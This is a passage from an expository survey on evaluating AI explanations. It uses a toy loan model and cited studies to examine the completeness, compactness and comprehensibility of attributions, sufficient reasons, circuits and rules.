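Coverage is easy to raise by making a rule less accurate. "Approve everyone" applies to all 16 inputs, but its precision is only 62.5%. A rule that lists all four of applicant A's feature values is never wrong but applies only to A. A rule's coverage therefore means little without its precision. Coverage, like fidelity, also depends on the mix of applicants.

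Some explanations that concern a single person have wide coverage. "With a guarantor you would have been approved" is a counterfactual for one refused applicant, but it is true of all six. The applicant cannot tell that from the sentence alone, which is why Sokol and Flach recommend stating the conditions under which an explanation holds.

### Whether every input gets an explanation

Singh and Cyras call explaining complete "if explanations can be given for model's outputs on any inputs". This is a property of an explainer, not of any one explanation. An explainer that produced a separate rule for each of the 16 loan applicants would be complete in this sense, even if every rule covered only one applicant.

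*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* states the same requirement as an axiom called Success, which requires the explainer to return at least one explanation for every input. Whether an explainer can satisfy Success depends on what counts as an explanation. Other kinds of reason may not exist, but a sufficient reason always does, because an input's feature values together determine the output.

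One such kind is the *global necessary reason*, a set of feature values that every input must have to get a given output. In the loan model, all six refused applicants lack a guarantor, so "no guarantor" is a global necessary reason for refusal. The ten approved applicants have no feature value in common, so approval has no global necessary reason. An explainer limited to these reasons would explain the six refusals and return nothing for the ten approvals. The paper proves that no such explainer can satisfy Success for every model, unless it can return empty explanations.

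The requirement is also very weak on its own. An explainer could meet it by giving all applicants a copy of their own application form, since the full list of feature values is always a sufficient reason. Applicants would always get an answer without learning which values mattered.

### Scores that add up to the output

For feature attributions, completeness usually means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and some baseline:

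*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φₙ* = *f*(*x*) − baseline

Shapley values have this property, which game theorists call efficiency, and so do integrated gradients.

The Shapley values for applicant A show where the property comes from. The baseline is the model's average output, 5/8. Fixing steady income leaves eight inputs, and the model approves six of them, so the average rises to 3/4. Fixing low debt instead has the same effect. Fixing either the guarantor alone or both steady income and low debt raises the average to 1. Home ownership never changes the average, so it scores 0 and we can leave it out.

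The other three features can be fixed in six orders. The table shows how much the average changes when each feature is fixed.

| Order | Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, guarantor | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| income, guarantor, debt | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| debt, income, guarantor | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| debt, guarantor, income | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
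| guarantor, income, debt | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| guarantor, debt, income | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Averaging each column gives A's Shapley values: 1/12 each for steady income and low debt, and 5/24 for the guarantor.

Every row adds up to 3/8, and so do the averages, because every order starts at 5/8 and ends at 1. Completeness in this sense requires only that the attributions add up to this total, however a method divides it. The total would be the same if we used only the last two rows and gave the guarantor all the credit. An attribution that gave 3/8 to home ownership and 0 to everything else would also be complete, although home ownership never affects the model.

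The total itself depends on the baseline. Integrated gradients uses a particular input as its baseline, for example an applicant with "no" for all four features. The method moves from this baseline to the real input in a straight line and adds up, along the way, how fast the output changes with each feature. It needs a smooth function, and one that agrees with the loan model on every yes/no input is

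*f* = *ID* + *G* − *IDG*

where yes is 1 and no is 0. Let all the features rise together from 0 to 1, with *t* as their common value. The output changes with income at the rate *D* − *DG* = *t* − *t*², and adding this up from 0 to 1 gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Debt gets the same score. For the guarantor, the rate is 1 − *ID* = 1 − *t*², which gives 2/3. The scores add up to 1, the difference between A's approval and the baseline applicant's refusal.

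The guarantor therefore scores 5/24 (56% of the total) in one complete attribution and 2/3 (67%) in another. Neither set of scores shows that, without a guarantor, A's income and debt help only in combination. Researchers have also proved that this kind of completeness conflicts with other properties people want attributions to have.

### Reasons why and reasons why not

A sufficient reason can be true and minimal and still be only one of several. If A learns that the guarantor was enough for approval, A may wrongly conclude that losing the guarantor would mean a refusal. A would still be approved because of steady income and low debt. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) addresses such mistakes, in which users infer something false that the explanation never stated. It proposes pairing explanations so that one fills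 the gaps in the other.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. Contrastive explanations are *dual* to sufficient reasons, meaning that changing a set of features can alter the output exactly when the set includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

To prove this, first suppose that *Y* shares no feature with some sufficient reason *S*. Changing the features in *Y* then leaves *S* intact, so the output stays the same. Now suppose that *Y* shares a feature with every sufficient reason. The features outside *Y* then contain no complete sufficient reason, so they do not fix the output, and some change to the features in *Y* must alter it.

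Applicant A's minimal sufficient reasons are {*G*} and {*I*, *D*}. A set that overlaps with both must contain the guarantor and either income or debt, so A's contrastive explanations are {*I*, *G*} and {*D*, *G*}. Likewise, the minimal sets that overlap with both contrastive explanations are {*G*} and {*I*, *D*}, the sufficient reasons.

*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* proves a duality of this kind between rules and counterfactuals and uses it to find rules. The method looks for a counterfactual that still satisfies the rule so far, then adds to the rule a feature that the counterfactual changed. For A, an empty rule allows a counterfactual that removes the steady income and the guarantor. If we add steady income to the rule, there is still a counterfactual that removes the guarantor and raises the debt. Adding low debt leaves no counterfactual, so the rule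 is now the sufficient reason {*I*, *D*}. One of the paper's algorithms, GreedyRuleCF, produced only rules that held for all possible inputs and contained no unnecessary conditions.

The duality gives one clear meaning to a complete set of reasons for an output. Anyone who has every minimal sufficient reason can work out every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. But the list of minimal sufficient reasons may be far too long to give to anyone. For example, a model might approve applicants who have at least 10 of 20 good features. For an applicant with all 20, any 10 form a minimal sufficient reason, and there are 184,756 ways to choose 10.

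### Complete explanations of images

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define completeness for a single set of pixels. They test such a set by masking parts of the image, which in their experiments means setting pixels to zero, and they use three definitions:

- A *sufficient* explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original class when the rest of the image is masked.
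- A *necessary* explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class when the rest of the image stays visible.
- A *complete* explanation passes both tests, and no smaller set inside it does.

"Sufficient" is weaker here than in the loan model because it concerns only one background, a fully masked one. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a few pixels are enough for a network to classify an image as a ladybug. Uncovering a handful more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to a newt. Kelly and Chockler also define a stronger version that must hold for a set of backgrounds. If the set contains every possible input, this version is equivalent to an abductive explanation.

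A *1-complete* explanation is a complete explanation that the network classifies with the same confidence as the original image. The definition is meant to exclude explanations that only just produce the right class. For example, the network recognised a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient pixels gave the right class with a confidence of only 0.04. Reaching the original confidence may require extra "adjustment" pixels.

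Computing such sets exactly is intractable in general, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them. Their algorithm ranks the pixels by their estimated influence on the classification. It then uncovers them one by one in a masked image while masking the same pixels in the original. It stops when the model assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and a different class to the second. This takes about six seconds per image on a ResNet50.

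The experiment used three networks and three collections of photographs. On average, a sufficient explanation took up about 4% of the image and a 1-complete explanation about 53%. Repeating the experiment with pixel rankings from two other explainers, LIME and Grad-CAM, gave similar figures for 1-complete explanations, 54% and 59%. The sufficient explanations varied much more in size. LIME's took up about 14% of the image, and Grad-CAM's ranged from about 2,600 pixels on one network to more than 30,000 on another.

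The gap between 4% and 53% is large enough to change what a reader would think the network relies on. For the washbasin, 1-completeness required 82% of the image. The extra pixels lowered the confidence from 0.757 to the original 0.6, so a "complete" explanation can include evidence that lowers the network's confidence.

A complete explanation in Kelly and Chockler's sense can still omit features that matter. In the loan model, suppose that masking a feature means switching it to "no". For applicant A, the set {*G*, *I*} is sufficient because it contains the guarantor, and necessary because masking both features makes the model reject A. The set is therefore complete, but it omits low debt, which has the same role in the formula as steady income. The set {*G*, *D*} is also complete, and it omits steady income.

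### Complete circuits

A circuit is complete if it contains everything in the network that is relevant to a behaviour, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as all the components the model uses for the task. Researchers usually test this by switching off parts of the network, or replacing their activity, and seeing how the behaviour is affected.

Networks often contain backup parts, which make simple knock-outs misleading. The loan model can be treated as a small network in which four parts each pass on one feature, and knocking out a part has the same effect as a "no". For applicant A, knocking out the guarantor part leaves the approval in place because income and debt still lead to it. Knocking out income or debt also changes nothing, because the guarantor still leads to approval. The "or" in the formula makes each route a backup for the other, so a researcher who removed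 one part at a time would conclude that no part matters.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues met real backups in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, fills in the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. They attributed the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are units that move information between words. When they knocked out the heads that supply the name, other heads that had contributed little before took over the job. Their test for completeness therefore removes the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model, and compares the results. If *C* is the circuit, *M* the whole model and *F* a measure of how well each performs the task, a complete circuit should satisfy

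*F*(*C* without *K*) ≈ *F*(*M* without *K*), for every set *K* of parts in *C*

In the loan model, a circuit with only the guarantor part approves A, as the whole model does. If we remove the guarantor from both, the circuit refuses A but the whole model still approves, so the test shows that the circuit lacks a backup. The test also reveals the omission in {*G*, *I*}, because without the guarantor that circuit has only steady income left and refuses A. Only a circuit with all three relevant parts passes for every *K*.

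The criterion is hard to check "for every set *K*" because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and researchers can try only some of them. A circuit may therefore pass every comparison they run and still omit a backup that an untested *K* would have revealed. Wang and colleagues reported that their tests supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps in their understanding of the behaviour.

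Later work often uses two cheaper tests. In the terms of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is causally necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour. It is causally sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the researcher replaces everything outside it with activity recorded on an altered input. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works out which omissions a removal test can detect. Suppose two parts feed a third, and the circuit includes only one of the two:

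- If the third part needs both inputs (an "and"), removing the incomplete circuit already stops it. Adding the missing input to the circuit makes no difference to the result, so the test can't detect the omission.
- If either input is enough (an "or"), the missing one keeps the third part going after the removal, and the test detects the omission.
- If the third part adds its inputs together, the missing one still has some effect after the removal, and again the test detects it.

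A sufficiency test has the opposite weakness. A circuit with only half of an "and" fails it, but a circuit with only half of an "or" passes. Using both tests is better than using either alone, but {*G*, *I*} passes both for applicant A even though it omits low debt.

*MechRL* (2026) trains a program to search for circuits. One of its checks is to remove the circuit from the full model, which should make the behaviour collapse. It also checks that a random set of connections of the same size doesn't work as well, and measures how much of the previously published circuits it recovers. A collapse shows that the circuit contains at least one part of every route to the behaviour, but the circuit could still be missing other parts of every route. Comparing it with published circuits helps only to the extent that those circuits are complete.

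Other recent results make it harder to trust a claim that a circuit is complete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the parts they select. This is a weaker test than keeping only the connections that the search identified, because the extra connections can help reproduce the model's behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that a search can return a substantially different circuit when researchers use different examples of the same concept, and at most one of these circuits can contain exactly the relevant parts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods, with 30 random starts for each task, on tasks that come with a reference circuit. The usual score for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour sometimes ranked worse circuits above better ones of the same size, and how often this happened depended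 on how the researchers intervened on the rest of the network.

Some of the largest research groups no longer make complete explanations their main goal. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. These decisions are weak evidence about whether a complete explanation is possible, since Lindsey also cites the growing need for practical safety work. But they suggest that researchers with full access to a model's internals don't expect one soon.

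### Whether one definition could cover all five

Completeness could be defined as the covered share of a whole, where the whole might be the system, the possible inputs, the inputs for which an explainer returns something, or the relevant parts of a network. This definition fits four of the five quantities, although one of them is a property of an explainer and the rest are properties of explanations.

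Attribution scores can't be read as shares of a whole, because a single score can exceed the total. Applicant B's lack of steady income has a negative Shapley value, so the guarantor's score, 10/24, is larger than the total, 9/24. Saying that the scores account for all of the difference in output only restates that they add up to it.

Even where the definition works, it doesn't settle what the explanation should cover. A's Shapley values are complete as scores but apply to only one of the 16 inputs, while the formula "(*I* and *D*) or *G*" covers all 16. But if the bank's program looks up its answers in a stored table, the formula describes none of the parts of the circuit that produce them.

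What an explanation needs to cover depends on what someone wants to do with it. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs every feature on a list to make a difference if changed. The scientist can weed out false leads and would rather have too many than miss a discovery. An omission that matters little to the applicant could make the same list useless to the scientist.

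Without such a choice, the same sentence can count as complete under one definition but not another. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a complete explanation as one that can serve as a sufficient reason for the output, so that ideally a person could predict the output from the explanation alone. "A has a guarantor" meets that description, but it is incomplete by Kelly and Chockler's definition because the model would approve A without a guarantor.

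## Compactness: how small an explanation can be

The explanation "A has a guarantor" is short because it names only one feature, whether or not it is complete. To measure compactness, someone has to decide what to count, and finding the smallest true explanation can be very hard, even though compactness looks like the easiest of the four criteria to define.

### What to count

The measures that Subhash and colleagues collected depend on the type of explanation. For rules, researchers count the rules, the conditions in the longest rule, or all the conditions together. For a linear surrogate, they count the weights that are not zero. For a feature attribution, they may count how many of the top features someone must keep for the model to perform almost as well as before, or they may calculate an entropy:

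entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* = |*φᵢ*| / Σ |*φⱼ*|

Here *pᵢ* is feature *i*'s share of the total score, ignoring signs. The entropy is 0 if one feature has the whole score, and it rises as the score spreads over more features. Applicant A's Shapley values have an entropy of 0.995. A's integrated gradients have a lower entropy, 0.868, because they give the guarantor a larger share. Both methods give scores to three features, so counting features would not distinguish them.

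The unit matters just as much for circuits. The circuit in GPT-2 small has only 26 parts if we count attention heads, or 18% of the model's 144 heads. Each head contains nearly 200,000 weights, so the circuit has about 5 million parts if we count weights.

Size also depends on the language of the explanation. Each description below gives exactly the loan model's outputs:

| Description of the loan model | Size |
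|---|---|
| Formula | 3 features, joined by one "and" and one "or" |
| Rules for approval, with refusal otherwise | 2 rules with 3 conditions in total |
| Decision tree that starts with the guarantor | 3 questions, 4 end points |
| Decision tree that starts with income | 4 questions, 5 end points |
| Table | 16 rows |

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function without home ownership and lists its eight cases in a table. Each additional yes/no feature doubles the size of the table, even if the feature doesn't affect the model's output.

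No language gives the shortest explanation of every model. Suppose a model checks for ten good features and approves anyone who has an odd number of them. That sentence describes the model fully, but a list of rules for approval needs 512 rules, each with ten conditions.

A path through a decision tree can also include conditions that the decision doesn't need. In the tree that starts with income, applicant B reaches approval by the path "no steady income, guarantor", although the guarantor alone is enough. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that in trees from state-of-the-art learning programs, often more than 80% of the paths include unnecessary conditions. Listing every condition on the path, the obvious way to explain a tree's decision, therefore often gives a longer explanation than necessary.

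### No unnecessary features, or the fewest features

A sufficient reason can be "as small as possible" in two senses. An abductive explanation is *minimal*, meaning it has no unnecessary features. A reason is *smallest* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. For applicant A, {*I*, *D*} and {*G*} are both minimal, but only {*G*} is smallest.

Minimal reasons for the same decision can differ greatly in size. For example, a model might approve anyone who has a guarantor or meets all of 30 other conditions. An applicant who qualifies both ways would have one minimal reason with a single feature and another with 30.

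The deletion algorithm, the loop that explained the two-input network, always finds a minimal reason. It starts with all the features and checks each in turn. If the others still in the set are sufficient, it drops that feature permanently. Otherwise, it keeps the feature. The minimal reason it finds depends on the order in which it checks the features.

Suppose the algorithm considers applicant A's features in the order income, debt, guarantor, home ownership. It drops income and then debt, because the guarantor is still in the set. It has to keep the guarantor, and it drops home ownership, so the result is {*G*}. If the guarantor comes first, the algorithm drops it, because income and debt are still in the set. It must then keep both, and the result is {*I*, *D*}.

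The algorithm needs to test each feature only once because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. If removing income leaves an insufficient set, every subset of that set is insufficient too, so the algorithm never has to reconsider a feature it kept. The method is older than machine-learning explanations. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace it to work from 1991 on finding contradictions in sets of constraints, and mention a view that it was implicit in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* of 1843.

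Finding a smallest reason is harder because deleting a feature that seems unnecessary can rule out the best answer, as dropping the guarantor did. Checking features one at a time does not reveal when this has happened. To be sure that no ten of an applicant's 40 features are sufficient, a program may in the worst case have to exclude all 848 million sets of ten.

The extra effort of finding a smallest reason may bring little benefit. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, experiments have not shown such reasons to be significantly smaller than the minimal ones that the deletion algorithm finds.

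### How hard the search is

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how the difficulty of such questions depends on the type of model. They compared decision trees (generalized slightly so that branches can merge), perceptrons (which add up weighted features and output "yes" if the total reaches a threshold) and multilayer perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network). They measured a tree's size by its number of edges and a network's size by the number of bits needed to write down its weights.

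Their results use standard classes of problems:

- PTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. These count as tractable.
- NP contains yes/no questions for which someone with the right evidence can quickly confirm a "yes". For coNP, the evidence confirms a "no".
- Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Even with the right choice in hand, confirming that it works can require solving a coNP problem.
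- #P contains counting problems, such as how many inputs lead to approval.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which would mean that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different.

| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
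|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features alter the output? | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A sufficient reason for a tree's output is easy to check by following every branch that agrees with the chosen values and seeing whether any ends in a different output. The deletion algorithm therefore finds a minimal reason quickly, but finding the smallest of all the sufficient sets is hard.

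A perceptron avoids this difficulty because its features act separately. Changing a feature can lower the total by at most a known amount, and these amounts add up. The smallest reason for a "yes" therefore fixes the features that could lower the total the most and lets the rest vary.

For a neural network, both the search and the check are hard, so the problem's complexity rises to Σ₂ᵖ. Ignatiev and colleagues note in their paper on counterfactuals that finding the shortest list of rules equivalent to a given one is at least as hard as any problem in that class.

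Barceló and colleagues suggest calling one type of model more interpretable than another if questions about it fall into an easier complexity class. By this standard, trees are more interpretable than neural networks on all the questions they compared. Neither trees nor perceptrons are more interpretable overall, because finding smallest reasons is easier for perceptrons and counting is easier for trees. Barceló and colleagues claim only that this notion of interpretability largely agrees with common opinion, not that it is the right one.

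A small change to a model can move the problem of finding its smallest explanation into a different complexity class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the majority label among the *k* most similar examples in its data. For yes/no features, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete when *k* is 1 and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when *k* is odd and at least 3.

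These results describe the worst case as models grow, and particular models can be much easier. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, even finding a minimal reason is hard in theory. But Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that solvers found minimal reasons for large forests faster than Anchor produced its rules, which carry no guarantee.

### Whether the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters

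The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, meaning a time whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three alternatives each. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, with a proof in the proof checker Lean.

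The results in the table place problems in classes and do not depend on ETH. Their practical meaning depends on P ≠ NP and similar assumptions. P ≠ NP is a weaker claim than ETH, because a 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ algorithm can still be slower than any fixed power of *n*. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps would refute ETH but not P ≠ NP.

Barceló and colleagues also argue that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones. That result uses parameterized complexity, a finer-grained theory with its own assumptions. ETH implies the best known of these, so the refutation of ETH removes one reason to believe that assumption but doesn't show that it is false.

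Some related work used ETH directly. *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (2025) studies how fast a program can find a hypothesis that explains an observation, given a set of known facts. Any lower bound in the paper that assumes ETH or its stronger version no longer has a basis, but the paper's algorithms still work.

The refutation doesn't make explainers faster either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

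### Accepting less than certainty

Sufficient reasons are often too large to be useful because they must hold without exception. A probabilistic version asks only that the output stay the same with probability at least *δ*. A set *S* is a *δ*-sufficient reason for the output on *x* if

Pr( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S* ) ≥ *δ*

where *z* is a random input. With *δ* = 1 and every input possible, this is the ordinary definition.

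Applicant C has steady income and low debt but no guarantor. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the model approves the following shares of the inputs that match C:

| Features of C that stay fixed | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt, no guarantor | 100% |
| Steady income, low debt | 100% |
| Steady income, no guarantor | 50% |
| Steady income | 75% |
| None | 62.5% |

A guarantee needs two features, income and debt. If 75% is good enough, steady income alone will do, and so will low debt alone.

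The table also shows why this relaxation makes the search harder. Adding "no guarantor" to "steady income" lowers the share from 75% to 50%, so a larger set can be a worse reason. The deletion algorithm relied on added features never lowering the share. With a threshold of 75%, it first tests dropping income, but low debt and no guarantor reach only 50%, so it keeps income. It keeps debt for the same reason, then drops the guarantor and returns {*I*, *D*}, although either feature alone would have been enough.

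A second round would correct this mistake, but repeating the process doesn't always help. In some models, dropping any one feature takes the probability below the threshold, but dropping several together does not. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) accepts sets of this kind, which it calls locally minimal, as a practical substitute.

A minimal ordinary reason for a decision tree's output is quick to find, but *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that no fast algorithm finds a minimal *δ*-sufficient reason for every tree unless P = NP. Fast algorithms do exist for some kinds of tree, including monotone trees, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal. The loan model is monotone.

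Approximation doesn't solve the problem. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish trees that have a very small and very reliable reason from trees in which even a moderately reliable reason must include almost all the features.

The relaxation costs soundness as well:

- Like any rule with exceptions, the reason "steady income" also applies to people whom the model refuses.
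- Like fidelity, the 75% depends on who applies. If 80% of a bank's applicants have high debt, 90% have no guarantor, and the features are independent, the model approves only 28% of those with steady income.
- With a threshold of 60%, the smallest reason for C's approval is the empty set, because the model approves 62.5% of all inputs. An explanation that names nothing would then pass.

### Reasons for the whole model

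A sufficient reason can also apply to a whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values fix the output for every input. Every model has exactly one minimal set of this kind, so the minimal set is also the smallest. For the loan model, it is {*I*, *D*, *G*}. For decision trees, the deletion algorithm finds this set quickly. But the set contains every feature that ever affects the output, which in a large model may be nearly all of them.

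*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) combines the global and probabilistic versions. It scores a set of features *S* by the probability that the model gives the same output for two applicants, one picked at random and the other picked at random from those who match the first on *S*. For the loan model, the empty set scores 53%, {*G*} scores 81%, {*G*, *I*} scores 87.5%, and the set of all three relevant features scores 100%.

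Bassan and colleagues prove in general that this average, unlike the score for a single applicant, never falls when *S* grows, so deletion again finds a minimal reason. If a fixed dataset replaces all possible inputs, deletion does this in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. If the features are also independent, a similar method comes within a bounded factor of the smallest global reason. For single decisions of neural networks, the same problems remain hard, and they show that even a bounded approximation to the smallest reason is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

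The average can hide large differences between applicants. {*G*} scores 81% because it determines the output for everyone with a guarantor, but two random applicants without one get the same output only 62.5% of the time. A bank could use this reason to summarise its model, but it would be a poor answer to a refused applicant.

### Sizes reached in practice

Boumazouza and colleagues compared their explainer, FAME, with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier. They explained the outputs of two networks that read handwritten digits and two that recognise traffic signs. Released pixels could change by up to 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs. They also combined the two methods, with FAME first releasing the pixels it can and VERIX+ then making the result minimal.

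| Network | Average size, VERIX+ alone | Average size, combined | Seconds, VERIX+ alone | Seconds, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 224 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 114 | 56.7 | 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 56.2 | 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185.0 | 138.1 |

A digit image has 784 pixels, so the combined explanations contain 29% of the image for one network and 14% for the other. Both methods aim for minimal sets, but the sizes of these sets differ by up to 29%, and on one network the combined method's explanations are larger. Knowing that an explanation has no unnecessary pixels therefore gives little information about its size.

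For the ResNet on small colour photographs, the full FAME procedure released an average of 241 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving 783, or 76% of the image, in the explanation. The explanation was this large even though the guarantee covers only changes of up to 2/255 of each pixel's range. Some of the remaining pixels are probably unnecessary, because FAME's bounds become looser in deeper networks. The main search took about 32 minutes per image.

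### Counting bits

Features, rules and pixels are different units, so we can't use their counts to judge whether a rule is more compact than a tree. Description length measures explanations in a common unit, the number of bits needed to write them in an agreed code.

Take a code with six symbols for the loan model: "and", "or" and the four features. Three bits are enough to tell six symbols apart. If we put each connective before the two things it joins, we need no brackets, and the formula becomes "or, and, *I*, *D*, *G*". Five symbols take 15 bits. The table takes 16 bits if we list only the outputs in a fixed order, with 1 for approval:

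0011001100111111

By this measure the table is barely longer than the formula, but the gap widens as the number of features grows. With ten features, of which the model still uses three, the formula takes 20 bits and the table takes 1,024.

Bits can also account for errors if the length of a list of corrections is added to the length of the explanation. The surrogate "approve only with a guarantor" is a single symbol, which takes 3 bits, and it is wrong about 2 of the 16 inputs. Stating the number of errors takes 5 bits, and identifying which of the 120 possible pairs they are takes 7, for a total of 15. The exact formula takes 20 bits, including the 5 that state it has no errors. With ten features, the surrogate is wrong about 128 inputs and the corrections alone take more than 550 bits, so the exact formula is much shorter overall.

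All these numbers depend on the code. The most general version of the idea, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing described. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount is negligible for a very long description, but it can be far more than the 15 bits of the loan formula. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so in practice researchers have to choose a particular code.

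A more basic objection is that the shortest code may not be the easiest to read. With four features, the shortest of the descriptions that allow for errors amounts to "approve with a guarantor, and also approve inputs 13 and 14". It is exact and 5 bits shorter than the formula, but it doesn't show that inputs 13 and 14 are the applicants with steady income and low debt. Subhash and colleagues define compactness as the mental effort that an explanation demands, but observe that the available formulas all measure some kind of size. Bits also measure size, and they don't reflect that "steady income" is easier to understand than "input 13".

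## Comprehensibility: whether people can use the explanation

Only a test with people can show whether a loan applicant can make sense of "approve input 13". Guidotti and colleagues complained that nobody had seriously tried to measure comprehensibility. A few months later, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues defined comprehensibility as a test score in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They had first published the idea in 2017.

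### Comprehension as a test score

Their model was the reading test for schoolchildren, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a rule or program *P* for a population *S* as the mean accuracy with which people from *S*, after studying *P* briefly and without seeing it again, can use it to classify new cases picked at random:

*C*(*S*, *P*) = average, over people in *S*, of the share of new cases that a person classifies as *P* does

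They also define inspection time, *T*(*S*, *P*), as the mean time people spend studying *P* before they apply it. They don't specify how long "brief" is, so two rules can have the same comprehensibility even if one takes ten times as long to learn.

Suppose a group of applicants reads the loan model's formula, then predicts the model's decisions on random cases from memory. Anyone who remembers the whole formula scores 100%. Someone who remembers only the part about the guarantor scores 87.5%, which is the fidelity of the surrogate "approve only with a guarantor". Someone who never read the formula and approves everybody scores 62.5%. A group average of 70% would therefore be weak evidence that the applicants had understood any of the formula.

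The definition compares people's answers with the explanation, not with the model. A reader who remembers "approve only with a guarantor" has fully comprehended that surrogate, even though it is wrong about two of the 16 inputs. This keeps comprehensibility separate from soundness, but it limits the definition to explanations that classify cases. A prototype or a list of attribution scores gives no output for a new applicant. To test people on those, researchers have to compare people's answers with the model's outputs, so a low score may mean either that the explanation was confusing or that it was false.

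### The first experiments

Muggleton and colleagues tested 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. The students read rules that defined a family relation but called it only "p", then answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between two people in a family tree. Some definitions used a helper concept that meant "parent" but also had a meaningless name.

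| Relation | Rules without the helper | Rules with the helper | Students who identified the relation | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 36% | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 64% | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 69% | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 41% | 4.2 |

The number of rules in a definition is a poor predictor of these scores. The average score was highest for "great-grandparent", which can take eight rules, and lowest for "ancestor", which never takes more than four. "Ancestor" was probably harder because its definition is recursive (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). Everyone saw the relations in the same order, so practice may have helped with "great-grandparent", but people had practised even more by the time they saw "ancestor", which was shown last.

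The helper concept shortens the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but the only benefit to scores that Muggleton and colleagues found was marginal. It was limited to that relation and to students who saw meaningless labels instead of "father" and "mother" and had not first been asked to name the relation. Students who could identify a relation scored much higher than those who misidentified it (5.75 versus 3.08 on "ancestor"). Longer times went with lower scores (a correlation of −0.38), so a long time is a rough sign of confusion.

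This experiment did not quite follow the definition, because the students saw the rules again alongside the first question, but it does show why the definition includes a population. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic answered every question correctly.

The second experiment tested a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. Michie called a learning program *weak* if its predictions improve with more data, *strong* if it also expresses in symbols what it has learned, and *ultra-strong* if people taught by it perform better than they would by studying the data themselves.

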